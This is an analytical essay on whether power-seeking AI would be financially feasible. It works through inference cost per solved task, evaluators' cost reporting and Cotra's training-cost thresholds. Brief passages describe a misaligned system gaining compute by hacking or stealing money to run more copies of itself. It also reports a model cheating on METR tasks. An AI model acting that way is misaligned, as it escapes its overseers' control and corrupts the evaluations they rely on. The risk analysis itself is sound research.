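# Inference Cost per Task as Evidence That Power-Seeking AI Would Be Financially Feasible

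## The premise and its financial clause

Power-seeking AI is AI that tries to gain and keep control over people, money, computers or other resources because control helps it reach its goals. Some researchers fear that such systems could permanently disempower humanity. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joe Carlsmith wrote while working at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, presents a leading version of the argument. It begins with a premise about what people will be able to build and pay for. The financial part of that premise has received little separate attention, although there is now a good deal of evidence on it because AI evaluators have begun to publish the cost of their test runs alongside the number of tasks solved.

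### The six premises

The argument has six steps, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build "APS systems", a class of AI systems with three properties set out below.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do seek it but still look attractive enough to deploy.
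4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in all.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly an event that drastically cuts the value of the futures open to humanity.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability and reached an overall risk of about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. He gave the first premise, the capability premise, a probability of 65%.

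APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has advanced capability if it can "outperform the best humans on some set of tasks" that bring significant power in today's world when done very well. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can qualify if they automate the tasks more or less completely. Carlsmith deliberately sets the bar below "superintelligence" and accepts that some systems that meet the bar might not be very threatening.

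Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make plans and carry them out in order to reach objectives. The standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, also meets the definition, but a thermostat does not. Neither does a language model that writes a business plan on request without using the plan to pursue anything.

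Strategic awareness requires a world model broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real environment. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board.

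### One probability for two conditions

The phrase "possible and financially feasible" joins two conditions, and a system could meet the first without the second. Carlsmith gives them a single probability. In his section on timelines he puts 65% on "developing APS systems will be possible/financially feasible before 2070", and he repeats the figure when he sums up the argument. He never defines the second condition, the financial clause, or specifies a budget or a buyer. The 65% could therefore reflect technical doubt alone, or it could combine an 80% chance that APS systems become possible with an 81% chance that, if they do, someone can afford them.

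He mentions cost nearby in two places. One of the forecasts he cites for orientation is a 2017 survey that asked experts when machines could do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers. The median probability for 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on how the question was worded. In a footnote, he says his favoured way of making the capability threshold precise is a similar condition, that machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than people. That footnote is about capability and does not define "financially feasible", and he adds that the dangers he describes could arise even if that condition is not met.

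Carlsmith writes that the premises are not precise enough for a prediction market, and he encourages others to sharpen them. Later discussions have mostly left the first premise as it was. In his 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he describes it as a question of when it will become possible to build dangerous systems, and leaves money out. His follow-up post, *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), reports how a group of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, assessed the argument. They gave the capability premise 80%, again as a single figure, but put only 40% on artificial general intelligence by 2070. Carlsmith notes that the two thresholds differ, so the answers can be consistent, but he doubts whether the difference is large enough to explain the gap. In *Instrumental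 convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) restates the six premises, labels the first "Possibility", and mentions only technological objections to it.

### Building a system and running it

Carlsmith uses the verbs "build" and "develop" in the capability premise but does not mention running the system. This omission matters because a system can be affordable to build but impractical to use.

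Suppose an engineer builds a machine that translates any contract without error but uses $40,000 of electricity per page, while a human translator charges $40 per page. Someone could afford to build the machine, but nobody would use it for a 1,000-page job, which would cost $40 million. An APS system could be in the same position. If it outperformed the best chemists but needed $100 million of computing to plan each experiment, it would meet the definition of advanced capability but would rarely be run.

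One could also place running costs under the second premise, since people have little incentive to deploy a ruinously expensive system. Carlsmith's wording allows this, because he says people have an "incentive" to build something if it is the cheapest or most efficient way of making a product that people want. Either placement works as long as the cost is counted exactly once. It can't be left out because one of the routes to power he lists is computing power, which would let a misaligned system run many copies of itself, and the number of copies anyone can run depends on what each one costs. The premise doesn't specify how low the cost must be, which is a separate choice.

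### Training, inference and tokens

AI models cost money at two stages, training and inference. In training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and then refine it for the work they want it to do. Inference is every later use of the finished model, from answering a question to repairing a program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer pays that once, however many people use the model, whereas inference cost, the cost of running the trained model, recurs with every task.

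Companies already pay development costs of this size, so these costs have not prevented today's leading systems from being built. They could still prevent an APS system from being built if training one cost far more. Even if a company could afford to train an APS system, it might be too expensive to use.

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. Providers usually charge per million tokens, with one rate for input (what the model reads) and a higher one for output (what it writes). In the simplest case the bill for a run is

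cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price).

For years, most gains in capability came from larger training runs. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from refinements after the main training run and from extra computing at the time of use. Reasoning models are the clearest case. They write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering, and each step adds output tokens. Using more computing on a task in this way to improve performance is called inference scaling. It shifts part of the cost of a capability from training, which the developer pays for once, to use, which someone has to pay for on each task. A test of the financial clause based only on training costs would therefore be incomplete.

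### Benchmarks, agents and the 50% time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 problems from real software projects, with tests that check whether a proposed repair works. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on such tests often overstates how useful a system is in practice.

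Many newer benchmarks test agents. An AI agent is a model inside software, called scaffolding, that lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line and work through a task in many rounds. These rounds make agents expensive because, in a common design, the model rereads the full record of its work in each one. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, the record is 100,000 tokens long after 50 rounds, but the model has read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) tokens, or 2.55 million. At an assumed input price of $2 per million tokens, the reading alone costs $5.10. Providers often discount text that the model has read before, but Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that input still accounted for most of the cost of coding agents with such discounts.

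To compare agents by the difficulty of what they can do, many researchers use a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, where length means the time that a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It runs each agent six times on each task, then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In a simple form,

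chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't imply an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are for a capable newcomer to the project. METR thinks someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

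The measure is also becoming less reliable at its upper end. Since May 2026, METR has marked values above 16 hours as unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June 2026, METR could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if the attempts with cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

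### Why the bill has to be reported

When a model simply answered a question, its listed prices and the length of the answer gave a fair estimate of the cost. This no longer works for reasoning models and agents, because their costs for the same task can differ widely.

Bai and colleagues measured how much token use varies by running eight models released in 2025 on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, four times each. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single coding question, and about 1,200 times as many as a model holding a conversation about code. When the same model repeated the same problem, its most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases total tokens differed by a factor of 30. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems. *Can your AI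 agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that replacing a full specification with a plain prose description of the problem raised token use by about 30%.

The extra spending did not reliably improve results either. Across four attempts at the same problem, Bai and colleagues found that success rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the costlier runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. The eight models also tended to use more tokens on the 100 problems they all failed than on the 230 they all solved, and customers pay for failures too. Two agents with the same score can therefore cost very different amounts to run, so a score published without its cost is evidence only for the technical half of the capability premise.

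The time a human needs for a task is a poor substitute for the missing figure. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long each repair would take a professional developer, and these estimates correlated only modestly with the number of tokens agents used (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). About 7% of the repairs estimated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair estimated at over an hour, and 11% of the repairs estimated at over an hour used fewer than the average repair estimated at under 15 minutes.

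## Choosing what counts as financially feasible

A cost figure bears on the financial clause only once there is a threshold to compare it with. Carlsmith offers none, and there are at least four reasonable candidates:

1. Affordability test: some company or state can pay for the system at all.
2. Labour test: the system does a task for less than the pay of the people it replaces.
3. Value test: the system does a task for less than the result is worth.
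4. Scale test: someone can pay to run the system in large numbers.

Whether a system counts as financially feasible can depend on the standard chosen. A system that cost $1 billion a year to run would pass the affordability test, because several governments and companies could pay for it. It would fail a standard that required running 10,000 copies, because nobody could pay $10 trillion a year.

The affordability test is closest to the ordinary meaning of "feasible". The Apollo programme was feasible although it was never going to make a profit. States buy weapons and scientific instruments without comparing their price with the price of labour, and they could want to buy an APS system on the same basis. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, by the research group Epoch AI, considers a US government project that would pool the private sector's AI computing power and invest in computing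 as large a share of national output as the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has made such a programme its top recommendation to Congress.

Most buyers, unlike states in an arms race, usually have reason to use AI only if it costs less than hiring people for the same work, such as reviewing contracts or repairing software. The labour test is therefore a good guide to ordinary commercial use. It is also the easiest of the four tests to apply, because evaluators can estimate both the AI's cost per solved task (the expected spending for one success, including failed attempts) and a qualified person's pay for the same work. The cost ratio is the AI's cost divided by the person's pay, and a system passes if the ratio is below 1.

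The comparison can't be made when no person could do the work. APS systems by definition outperform the best humans on some tasks, and there is no going rate for a vaccine design that every human team has failed to produce. The value test still applies in such cases. A company that expects to earn $50 million from a new battery material has reason to pay $5 million for the run that finds it, regardless of what chemists earn. But value varies from buyer to buyer, and buyers often learn it only afterwards.

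The scale test matters because much of what people hope and fear from AI depends on how many copies can run. One more excellent researcher makes little difference to a large company, but 100,000 could transform an industry. Applying the test requires choosing a number of copies and a budget. At $1 million per copy per year, 100,000 copies would cost $100 billion a year, assuming there were enough chips to run them.

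If people already pay $4,000 for a task, the result must be worth at least that much to them, so a system that passes the labour test on that task also passes the value test. A system can pass the value test and still fail the labour test. It can also pass either the labour test or the scale test without passing the other. A shortage of chips could limit how many copies of a very cheap system can run, while a rich state could run thousands of copies that each cost more than a human employee.

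### Building cost and running cost

The four tests apply to different costs. If B is the building cost (training and the experiments that lead up to it), r the running cost per task (for language models, mostly inference cost) and N the number of tasks the system does in its lifetime, then

average cost per task = B/N + r.

With B at $1 billion and r at $50, the average is $1,050 over a million tasks but only $60 over 100 million.

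The affordability test depends mainly on B, because someone has to raise the whole sum before there is a system to use. They also need enough money to run at least one copy for long enough to do something with it. For anyone deciding whether to use a finished system, the labour and value tests depend on r, because B is already spent. A developer deciding whether to build the system has to consider the average cost, and will hold back if it expects too few tasks to recover B. The scale test depends on r multiplied by a very large number of tasks. Reports of cost per task therefore help assess whether the labour, value and scale tests are met, but provide little evidence about whether anyone could afford to build the system.

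### Cotra's affordability threshold

Early forecasters based their thresholds on the cost of the hardware needed to run an AI. In the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra recalled that forecasters in the tradition of Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as the human brain cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. She objected that this threshold leaves out the cost of finding the right program.

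Cotra's report put the threshold on the building side, and it remains the main earlier attempt to define feasibility there. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would make the economy grow about ten times faster. She based the estimates on biology, for instance on the computing power of the human brain or the computation that evolution performed in producing it. Training becomes affordable in the first year when

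FLOP needed ≤ FLOP per dollar × the most anyone would spend on one training run,

where FLOP are floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Epoch AI summarises the framework as two questions: how much computing the training would take, and how likely it is that anyone could afford that much in a given year.

Cotra assumed that spending on the final training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and double about every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's annual GDP. To set the ceiling, she inferred from the Manhattan Project and Apollo that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years. Because transformative AI would be worth more, she raised this to 1% for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total. She also assumed that a whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, which leaves 1% for the run itself, or $300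 billion in a $30 trillion economy.

Under the approach she trusted most, her middle estimates of the computing needed ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. In 2020 a dollar bought very roughly 10^17 FLOP, so even the lowest estimate implied a cost of $100 trillion, more than the world's output that year. That cost would have to fall about 330-fold to fit a $300 billion budget. Cotra expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to reduce costs on this scale, and her median date for an affordable training run was 2052. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of the forecast, reports that she underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, a measure that combines willingness to spend with hardware prices and other factors.

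Her threshold is what someone would be willing to pay, which is stricter than what someone could pay. Several companies can afford a sum for years before one of them decides to risk it. In the interview with Filan, she said that if training cost only $1 million, someone would very likely have done it already, but she was undecided at $30 billion.

Cotra also estimated the computing needed to run the model, but used it only as a step towards the training figure. Her central estimate was 10^16 FLOP per second of thinking at human speed. That comes to 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP an hour, which would cost about $360 at the 2020 rate. If running costs also fell 330-fold by the time training became affordable, an hour would cost about $1. On these numbers, anyone who could pay to train the model could run it for far less than a professional's wage, so a separate test of running costs would have added little.

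The calculation assumes that the model thinks at roughly human speed and uses a fixed amount of computing per second. Inference scaling undermines that assumption, because a system that writes out months' worth of reasoning, or tries a problem thousands of times, can cost far more per task than the hourly figure suggests. Such a system could meet Cotra's threshold and still fail the labour test. Her description of the finished product partly addresses this problem, since it is a virtual worker who does remote jobs "about as cheaply and quickly" as a person, with many copies in use. She treated such workers as enough for a transformation, though not quite necessary.

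Carlsmith's 65% probability for the capability premise partly reflects this threshold, which tests only whether training is affordable. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he says that his views on timelines come partly from Open Philanthropy's investigations, including Cotra's, and he cites her model's estimate of more than 65% for transformative AI by 2070.

### "Better and more cheaply than human workers"

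The condition in Carlsmith's footnote on capability is a more precise threshold than any phrase in the premise itself. It amounts to the labour test with the added requirements that the machine do the work better and do so across nearly all human jobs.

Carlsmith notes that the threat requires less than this, because an APS system has to excel only at some set of tasks that bring power. A system might break into computer networks better than any human team but cost more than a cleaner when it controls a cleaning robot. It would fail the condition in the footnote, but that would not make it less dangerous. Carlsmith says he has not yet heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

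The footnote is most useful as a sufficient condition for the financial clause. If machines could do nearly everything better and more cheaply than people, and some of those machines planned and were strategically aware, it would be hard to deny that APS systems were financially feasible. If machines fell short of that standard, we could conclude little about whether APS systems were financially feasible. A narrower condition would fit the premise better, namely that machines are better and cheaper than people at the tasks that bring power.

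### A $30,000 research project

Suppose an AI system completes a research project for $30,000, including failed attempts. A person would do the same project for $4,000, working 40 hours at $100 an hour. The system costs 7.5 times as much, so it fails the labour test. It easily passes the part of the affordability test that covers running costs, since almost any company could pay $30,000, but this doesn't establish whether anyone could pay to build the system.

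Whether a project passes the value test depends on the buyer. Suppose the project helps a drug company decide whether to go ahead with a $2 million trial, and has a 5% chance of saving the company from a worthless one. The result is worth $100,000 on average, well above the AI's $30,000 cost. Even so, the company would rather pay a person $4,000 for the same answer. It would choose the AI only if the AI's version were worth at least $26,000 more, perhaps because it arrived sooner. If the AI needs one working day and the person five, the AI is the better purchase when each day of delay costs the company more than $6,500.

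A value test that ignores the alternatives would therefore overstate the demand for expensive AI. A useful test compares the buyer's gain from the AI, after paying for it, with the gain from the best alternative. The two tests give the same result on tasks that nobody else can do.

The scale test requires the cost of a year of full-time work, which is about 2,000 hours, or 50 such projects. At these prices, a year of work costs $1.5 million if the AI does it and $200,000 if a person does. A budget of $1 billion would buy AI work equal to that of about 670 researchers for a year, which might be enough for a secret weapons programme but would hardly transform an economy.

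### Which test the later premises need

The second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems, seems to need the labour test or the value test. Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly, so it is enough for an APS system to be the cheapest way of doing the work. It must therefore compete with the other ways, including AI systems that lack agentic planning or strategic awareness. If a set of simple, specialised programs did the same research for a tenth of the price, few people would buy an APS system to do it, even if the system cost far less than human researchers.

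Much of what he says about deployment fits the value test better than the labour test. The motives he lists include power, prestige and the need to keep up with competitors, as well as profit. He also imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees to be cleverer than people, and that these chimpanzees could design a vaccine during a pandemic or help someone win a senate race. People would still be tempted to use them even if their upkeep cost many times a scientist's salary.

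The fourth premise is about the damage deployed systems do "collectively", and the fifth is about power-seeking that disempowers humanity "in aggregate". If the danger comes from many systems, these premises may need the scale test. Carlsmith expects the number of actors able to create APS systems to grow, and thinks a larger number raises the risk that some of them will be careless. Falling costs would increase both the number of actors and the number of copies each could run.

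A single dangerous system may need to pass only the affordability test. Carlsmith counts disempowerment by one system as well as by many, and notes that someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. But the fewer copies there are, the more capable each one has to be. As he points out, a system can far outperform the best individual workers and still fall short of the best human organisations with the best technology. A system so expensive that only one state could run it, and could run only one copy, would have to overcome those organisations more or less alone.

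Once a system seeks power, its owner's budget may no longer limit how much computing it can use. Carlsmith lists buying, renting and hacking among the ways it could obtain more, and it could raise money by selling services, investing or stealing. A system that earned more from its work than the work cost to run could pay for more copies of itself. It would then move from passing the value test to passing the scale test without its owner spending more.

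Anyone who estimates the probability of the financial clause should therefore say which test they are using. Evaluation reports bear most directly on the labour test. A cost ratio below 1 on tasks that bring power would be strong evidence for the financial clause as far as running costs are concerned. A ratio above 1 would be weaker evidence against it, because a state might still be able to afford the system, or a buyer with no good alternative might still find it worth the price.

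## Working out the cost of a solved task from an evaluation report

Evaluators rarely publish a cost per solved task. They usually publish a score and the average cost per attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The best entry in the 2025 competition of ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI systems on visual puzzles, solved 24% of them at a compute cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A hundred puzzles would therefore cost $20 and yield 24 solutions, or about $0.83 per solution. The same calculation works for more expensive agents, but the result can be badly wrong if the evaluator left out part of the cost or if the system cannot solve some of the tasks.

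### From attempts to solutions

Let c be the cost per attempt and p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and suppose a buyer keeps trying until one does. The first attempt costs c whatever happens. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the buyer faces the same expected cost again. The expected total E therefore satisfies

E = c + (1 − p)E,

which gives

cost per solved task = c/p.

An agent that costs $4 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time needs 2.5 attempts on average, so a solved task costs $10.

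The buyer also has to find out which attempts succeeded. A benchmark comes with an answer key or a set of tests, but a company that asks an agent to repair its software usually has to pay someone to review the result. If each check costs v, then

cost per solved task = (c + v)/p.

If checking each attempt takes $15 of an engineer's time, the same agent costs ($4 + $15)/0.4 = $47.50 per solved task. Checking accounts for $37.50 of that, because the engineer reviews 2.5 attempts on average, so a solved task would cost $37.50 even if the model were free. If automatic tests can reject the failures at negligible cost, the engineer reviews only the attempt that passes, and a solved task costs $10 + $15 = $25.

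Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, so each has the same chance of success however many have failed before. They also assume that checks catch every failure. Suppose the engineer misses one wrong answer in five. The buyer then accepts 52% of attempts (the 40% that are right and 12% that are wrong) and spends only $36.54 per accepted answer, but 23% of the accepted answers are wrong. If each accepted wrong answer does $100 of damage, the expected damage is $12 per attempt, and the cost per solved task rises to ($4 + $15 + $12)/0.4 = $77.50.

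Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed a standard measure for comparing language models. The measure, called cost-of-pass, is c/p, where c is the cost of one attempt at a problem and p is the probability that the attempt succeeds. They estimate c from token counts and list prices, and p from repeated attempts at each problem. If a model never solves a problem, p is zero and the cost-of-pass is infinite. For each problem they also calculate a "frontier" cost-of-pass, the lowest among the available models and a human expert, who they assume always succeeds.

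They tried this on ten models released in 2024 and early 2025, with eight attempts at each of up to 128 problems from six datasets. On two-digit addition, the small model Llama-3.1-8B was right 89% of the time and OpenAI's o1 was always right, yet a correct sum cost about 400 times as much with o1. Asking a model the same question three or four times and taking the majority answer, a popular way to raise scores, did not lower the frontier cost on any of the six datasets.

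The main results in *Cost-of-Pass* leave out checking, tool fees and waiting time, but Erol and colleagues show how to add each to the cost of an attempt. For a customer-service agent, they would count the pay of an expert who reviews the conversation and the loss when the agent books the wrong flight.

A useless system can look cheap if the evaluation leaves out the cost of checking its answers. Erol and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B guess at random on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Its cost-of-pass was about a fiftieth of a cent, while the best genuine result was $8.07. The figure is so low because a guess costs almost nothing, about one in four is right, and the answer key shows which ones for free. If someone had to spend $15 checking each guess, a right answer would cost about $60, slightly more than the $58 they estimate an expert would charge to answer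 the question.

### Tasks the system never solves

When tasks differ in difficulty, repeated attempts at a task are not independent, because a failure is evidence that the task is hard. Suppose the agent in the example can never solve 30% of the tasks but still succeeds in 40% of attempts overall. It must then succeed in 0.4/0.7, or about 57%, of attempts on the other 70% of tasks. A buyer who knew which tasks the agent could solve would pay $7 per solved task, not counting the cost of checking. Without that knowledge, a buyer who kept retrying each task until it was solved would spend without limit on the first impossible one.

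In practice buyers stop after some number of attempts. The more they allow, the more they spend on impossible tasks:

| Attempts allowed per task | Share of tasks solved | Cost per solved task | With $15 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $10.00 | $47.50 |
| 2 | 57% | $11.20 | $53.20 |
| 5 | 69% | $15.70 | $74.56 |
| 10 | 70% | $24.15 | $114.70 |

Going from five attempts per task to ten solves only one more task in a hundred, and each extra solution costs about $610, excluding the cost of checking. The ratio c/p is still correct for a buyer who tries every task once and accepts that most will fail, but it understates the cost for a buyer who wants nearly all the solvable tasks done.

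A figure of 30% is realistic, since GPT-5 always failed at about a third of METR's tasks near the limit of its ability. The results in *Cost-of-Pass* show how far such tasks can distort a comparison. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 contest mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 12.5% of attempts at an average cost of $0.00022 per attempt. Dividing the average cost by the success rate gives less than $0.002 per solved problem. o1 cost $0.52 per attempt and succeeded 72.5% of the time, which gives $0.72 per solved problem.

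When Erol and colleagues calculated costs problem by problem, with an expert at $20 per problem as the fallback, the ranking reversed. The average problem cost $15.33 with Llama and $2.85 with o1. The Llama figure is what one would expect if the model never solved 23 of the 30 problems and the expert had to do them.

Evaluators can seldom be sure which tasks an agent has no chance of solving. Even with METR's six runs per task, an agent with a 10% chance of success on a task has a 53% chance of failing all six. ARC Prize uses a single run, so its results can't distinguish puzzles that a system reliably solves from those it solved by luck. Small errors in the measured success rate also matter most when the rate is low. If the true rate is 2% and an evaluator measures 4%, the estimated cost per solved task is half what it should be.

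### What evaluators count as cost

Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models and the services that host them, publishes a "cost per task" for each model. According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, the company multiplies the input, cached and output tokens by their prices, weights the resulting costs by the importance of each test, and divides by the number of tasks. When it introduced the measure in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was the most expensive model at $3.25 per task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

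These are costs per attempt, and dividing them by the model's headline score doesn't give the cost per solved task. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.78 per task and scored 56 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines pass rates with ratings from head-to-head comparisons and a measure of how often a model avoids making up facts. The score therefore doesn't mean that the model solved 56% of the tasks. To calculate the cost per solved task, readers need the cost and pass rate for a single test, such as one in which an agent carries out tasks on a command line.

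ARC Prize makes the conversion easier. For its first two sets of puzzles, it publishes the outputs, running times, costs and individual task scores of its public tests, so anyone can divide total spending by the number of puzzles solved. METR publishes the raw data behind its time horizons but doesn't list a dollar cost beside each one. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked for the costs, METR told him the request wasn't simple. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run leading models at large computing budgets on tests in cybersecurity, software, mathematics and healthcare. Its results show how the success rate changes with the number of tokens, and a reader can work out what those tokens cost.

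The four organisations also differ in how they treat runs that fail for technical reasons. Artificial Analysis repeats a request up to 30 times if the provider's service fails, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If a model can't produce a full set of answers, ARC Prize marks the remaining tasks as incorrect, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. METR often restarts runs when its own equipment fails. An unreliable service therefore lowers p in one organisation's figures but may not affect it in another's.

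Cached input, which is stored text that an agent rereads at a discount, can cut the bill several-fold. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, with a 90% discount for reading stored text and a 25% surcharge for storing it. Of the 2.55 million tokens that the agent reads in the earlier 50-round example, only 100,000 are new. Reading all of them at full price costs $25.50. If the provider stores everything, the new text costs $1.25 and the rereading $2.45, for a total of $3.70. An estimate based only on the total number of input tokens could therefore be wrong by a factor of about seven.

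Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *The Price of Progress* when they reconstructed the cost of past benchmark runs from token counts and archived prices. They could ignore cached tokens on GPQA-Diamond, which used few. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs, cached tokens made up a significant part of the cost, and the researchers had to use current cache prices because they had no historical ones. They urge evaluators to publish more data on prices and computing use. Artificial Analysis now counts cached tokens. It bases its figures on how often each model's provider finds text in its cache in live use, since a single test run may be unusual.

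Token bills also leave out non-token costs. Artificial Analysis runs its agents on rented machines, but its cost per task is defined to include only tokens. In a note on measures of ability, METR (2026) recommends that evaluators include all costs, such as the cost of running an experiment. The omitted costs may be small for an agent that edits a few files, but they could be most of the total for an agent that trains a new AI model on hundreds of chips to test an idea.

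Even automatically scored tests need some human checking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to flag runs in which an agent may have cheated, and several people then review those runs. Their time is part of v. A company that relied on the same agent would need similar checks or have to accept some false successes.

### Means, medians and budget caps

Two accurate summaries of the same runs can give very different costs. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts. Four succeed, costing $1, $2, $2 and $3, and six fail, costing $3, $4, $5, $5, $6 and $9. The total is $40, so the mean cost per attempt is $4 and the cost per solved task is $10. The median successful attempt costs only $2. This median describes a typical success but leaves out the money spent on failures, so publishing it alone would understate the cost per solved task by a factor of five. The gap is wider when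 failures cost more than successes, as they tend to with coding agents, which use more tokens on problems they can't solve.

A cap on spending per run changes both the cost per solved task and the score. If the evaluator stops every run at $3, the four successful runs still finish and the total falls to $26, or $6.50 per solved task. At $2, one success is lost and the cost per solved task is $6.33. At $1, only one run succeeds and the cost is back to $10. A cap saves money by ending runs that would fail, but if it is too low, it also cuts off runs that would have succeeded.

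Token caps matter more now because newer models make better use of large budgets, whereas many older models soon stopped improving as their budgets grew. In work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical cybersecurity tests allow. With the extra tokens, they succeeded more often and solved some tasks for the first time. Under the usual cap, those tasks would have had a success rate of zero and therefore an infinite cost per solved task, although the models could solve them for a finite sum.

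Evaluators choose caps for different reasons. METR sets token limits but checks that each model had enough tokens, so its scores are closer to a model's best performance than to its performance under a tight token limit. ARC Prize limits each run through its puzzles to $10,000 and leaves more expensive systems off its leaderboard, so the leaderboard doesn't show what a solution costs at higher spending. In one analysis, AISI capped usage at 2.5 million tokens because, as METR notes, the models otherwise succeeded too often for AISI to calculate time horizons.

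A cap on tokens also limits spending only loosely. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, which include $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 million tokens cost $2.50 if the model reads them all from the cache and $125 if it writes them all. For the financial clause, the most useful report would give the success rate at several dollar budgets, so that readers could find the budget with the lowest cost per solved task.

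### List price and real cost

Nearly all of these figures are based on the prices providers charge. ARC Prize says it uses retail prices and ignores providers' margins and internal costs. For a few systems it has had to use a different model's prices, and such estimates can change a great deal later, as the one for OpenAI's o3 did. When several companies host a model, the figure also depends on whose price is used. Artificial Analysis may use the median price, whereas Gundlach and colleagues use the lowest.

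The provider's real cost is what it spends on chips, electricity, buildings and staff to run the model. The list price can be higher, to pay for training and earn a profit, or lower if the provider wants to win customers and has investors willing to cover the losses. Temporary discounts are common. Claude Sonnet 5 launched at promotional prices, and at full price it would cost more per task than the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that the model cost $0.58 per task in September 2026, with a discount due to expire at the end of the year.

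There is little direct evidence on whether the leading companies sell inference above cost. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That total doesn't show whether inference is sold above cost, because AI companies also use computing to train models and run experiments. An overall loss wouldn't show that inference is sold below cost, either. A company that earns $10 from customers, spends $6 on serving them and spends $8 on training its next model loses $4, even though it earns more from customers than it spends on serving them.

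The best indirect evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can download and run. Gundlach and colleagues expect competition to keep the prices of these models close to the cost of the hardware. If several independent hosts keep selling a model at some price for years, that price probably covers the cost of running it, since the hosts have no other product to subsidise and no training bill to recover. The argument is weaker for hosts that are spending investors' money. It is also weak evidence about the margins on the most capable closed models, which may be larger models that need more hardware per token. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell somewhat faster for closed models than for open ones, and they attribute part of the difference to shrinking margins. If they are right, closed models used to sell well above cost but may no longer do so.

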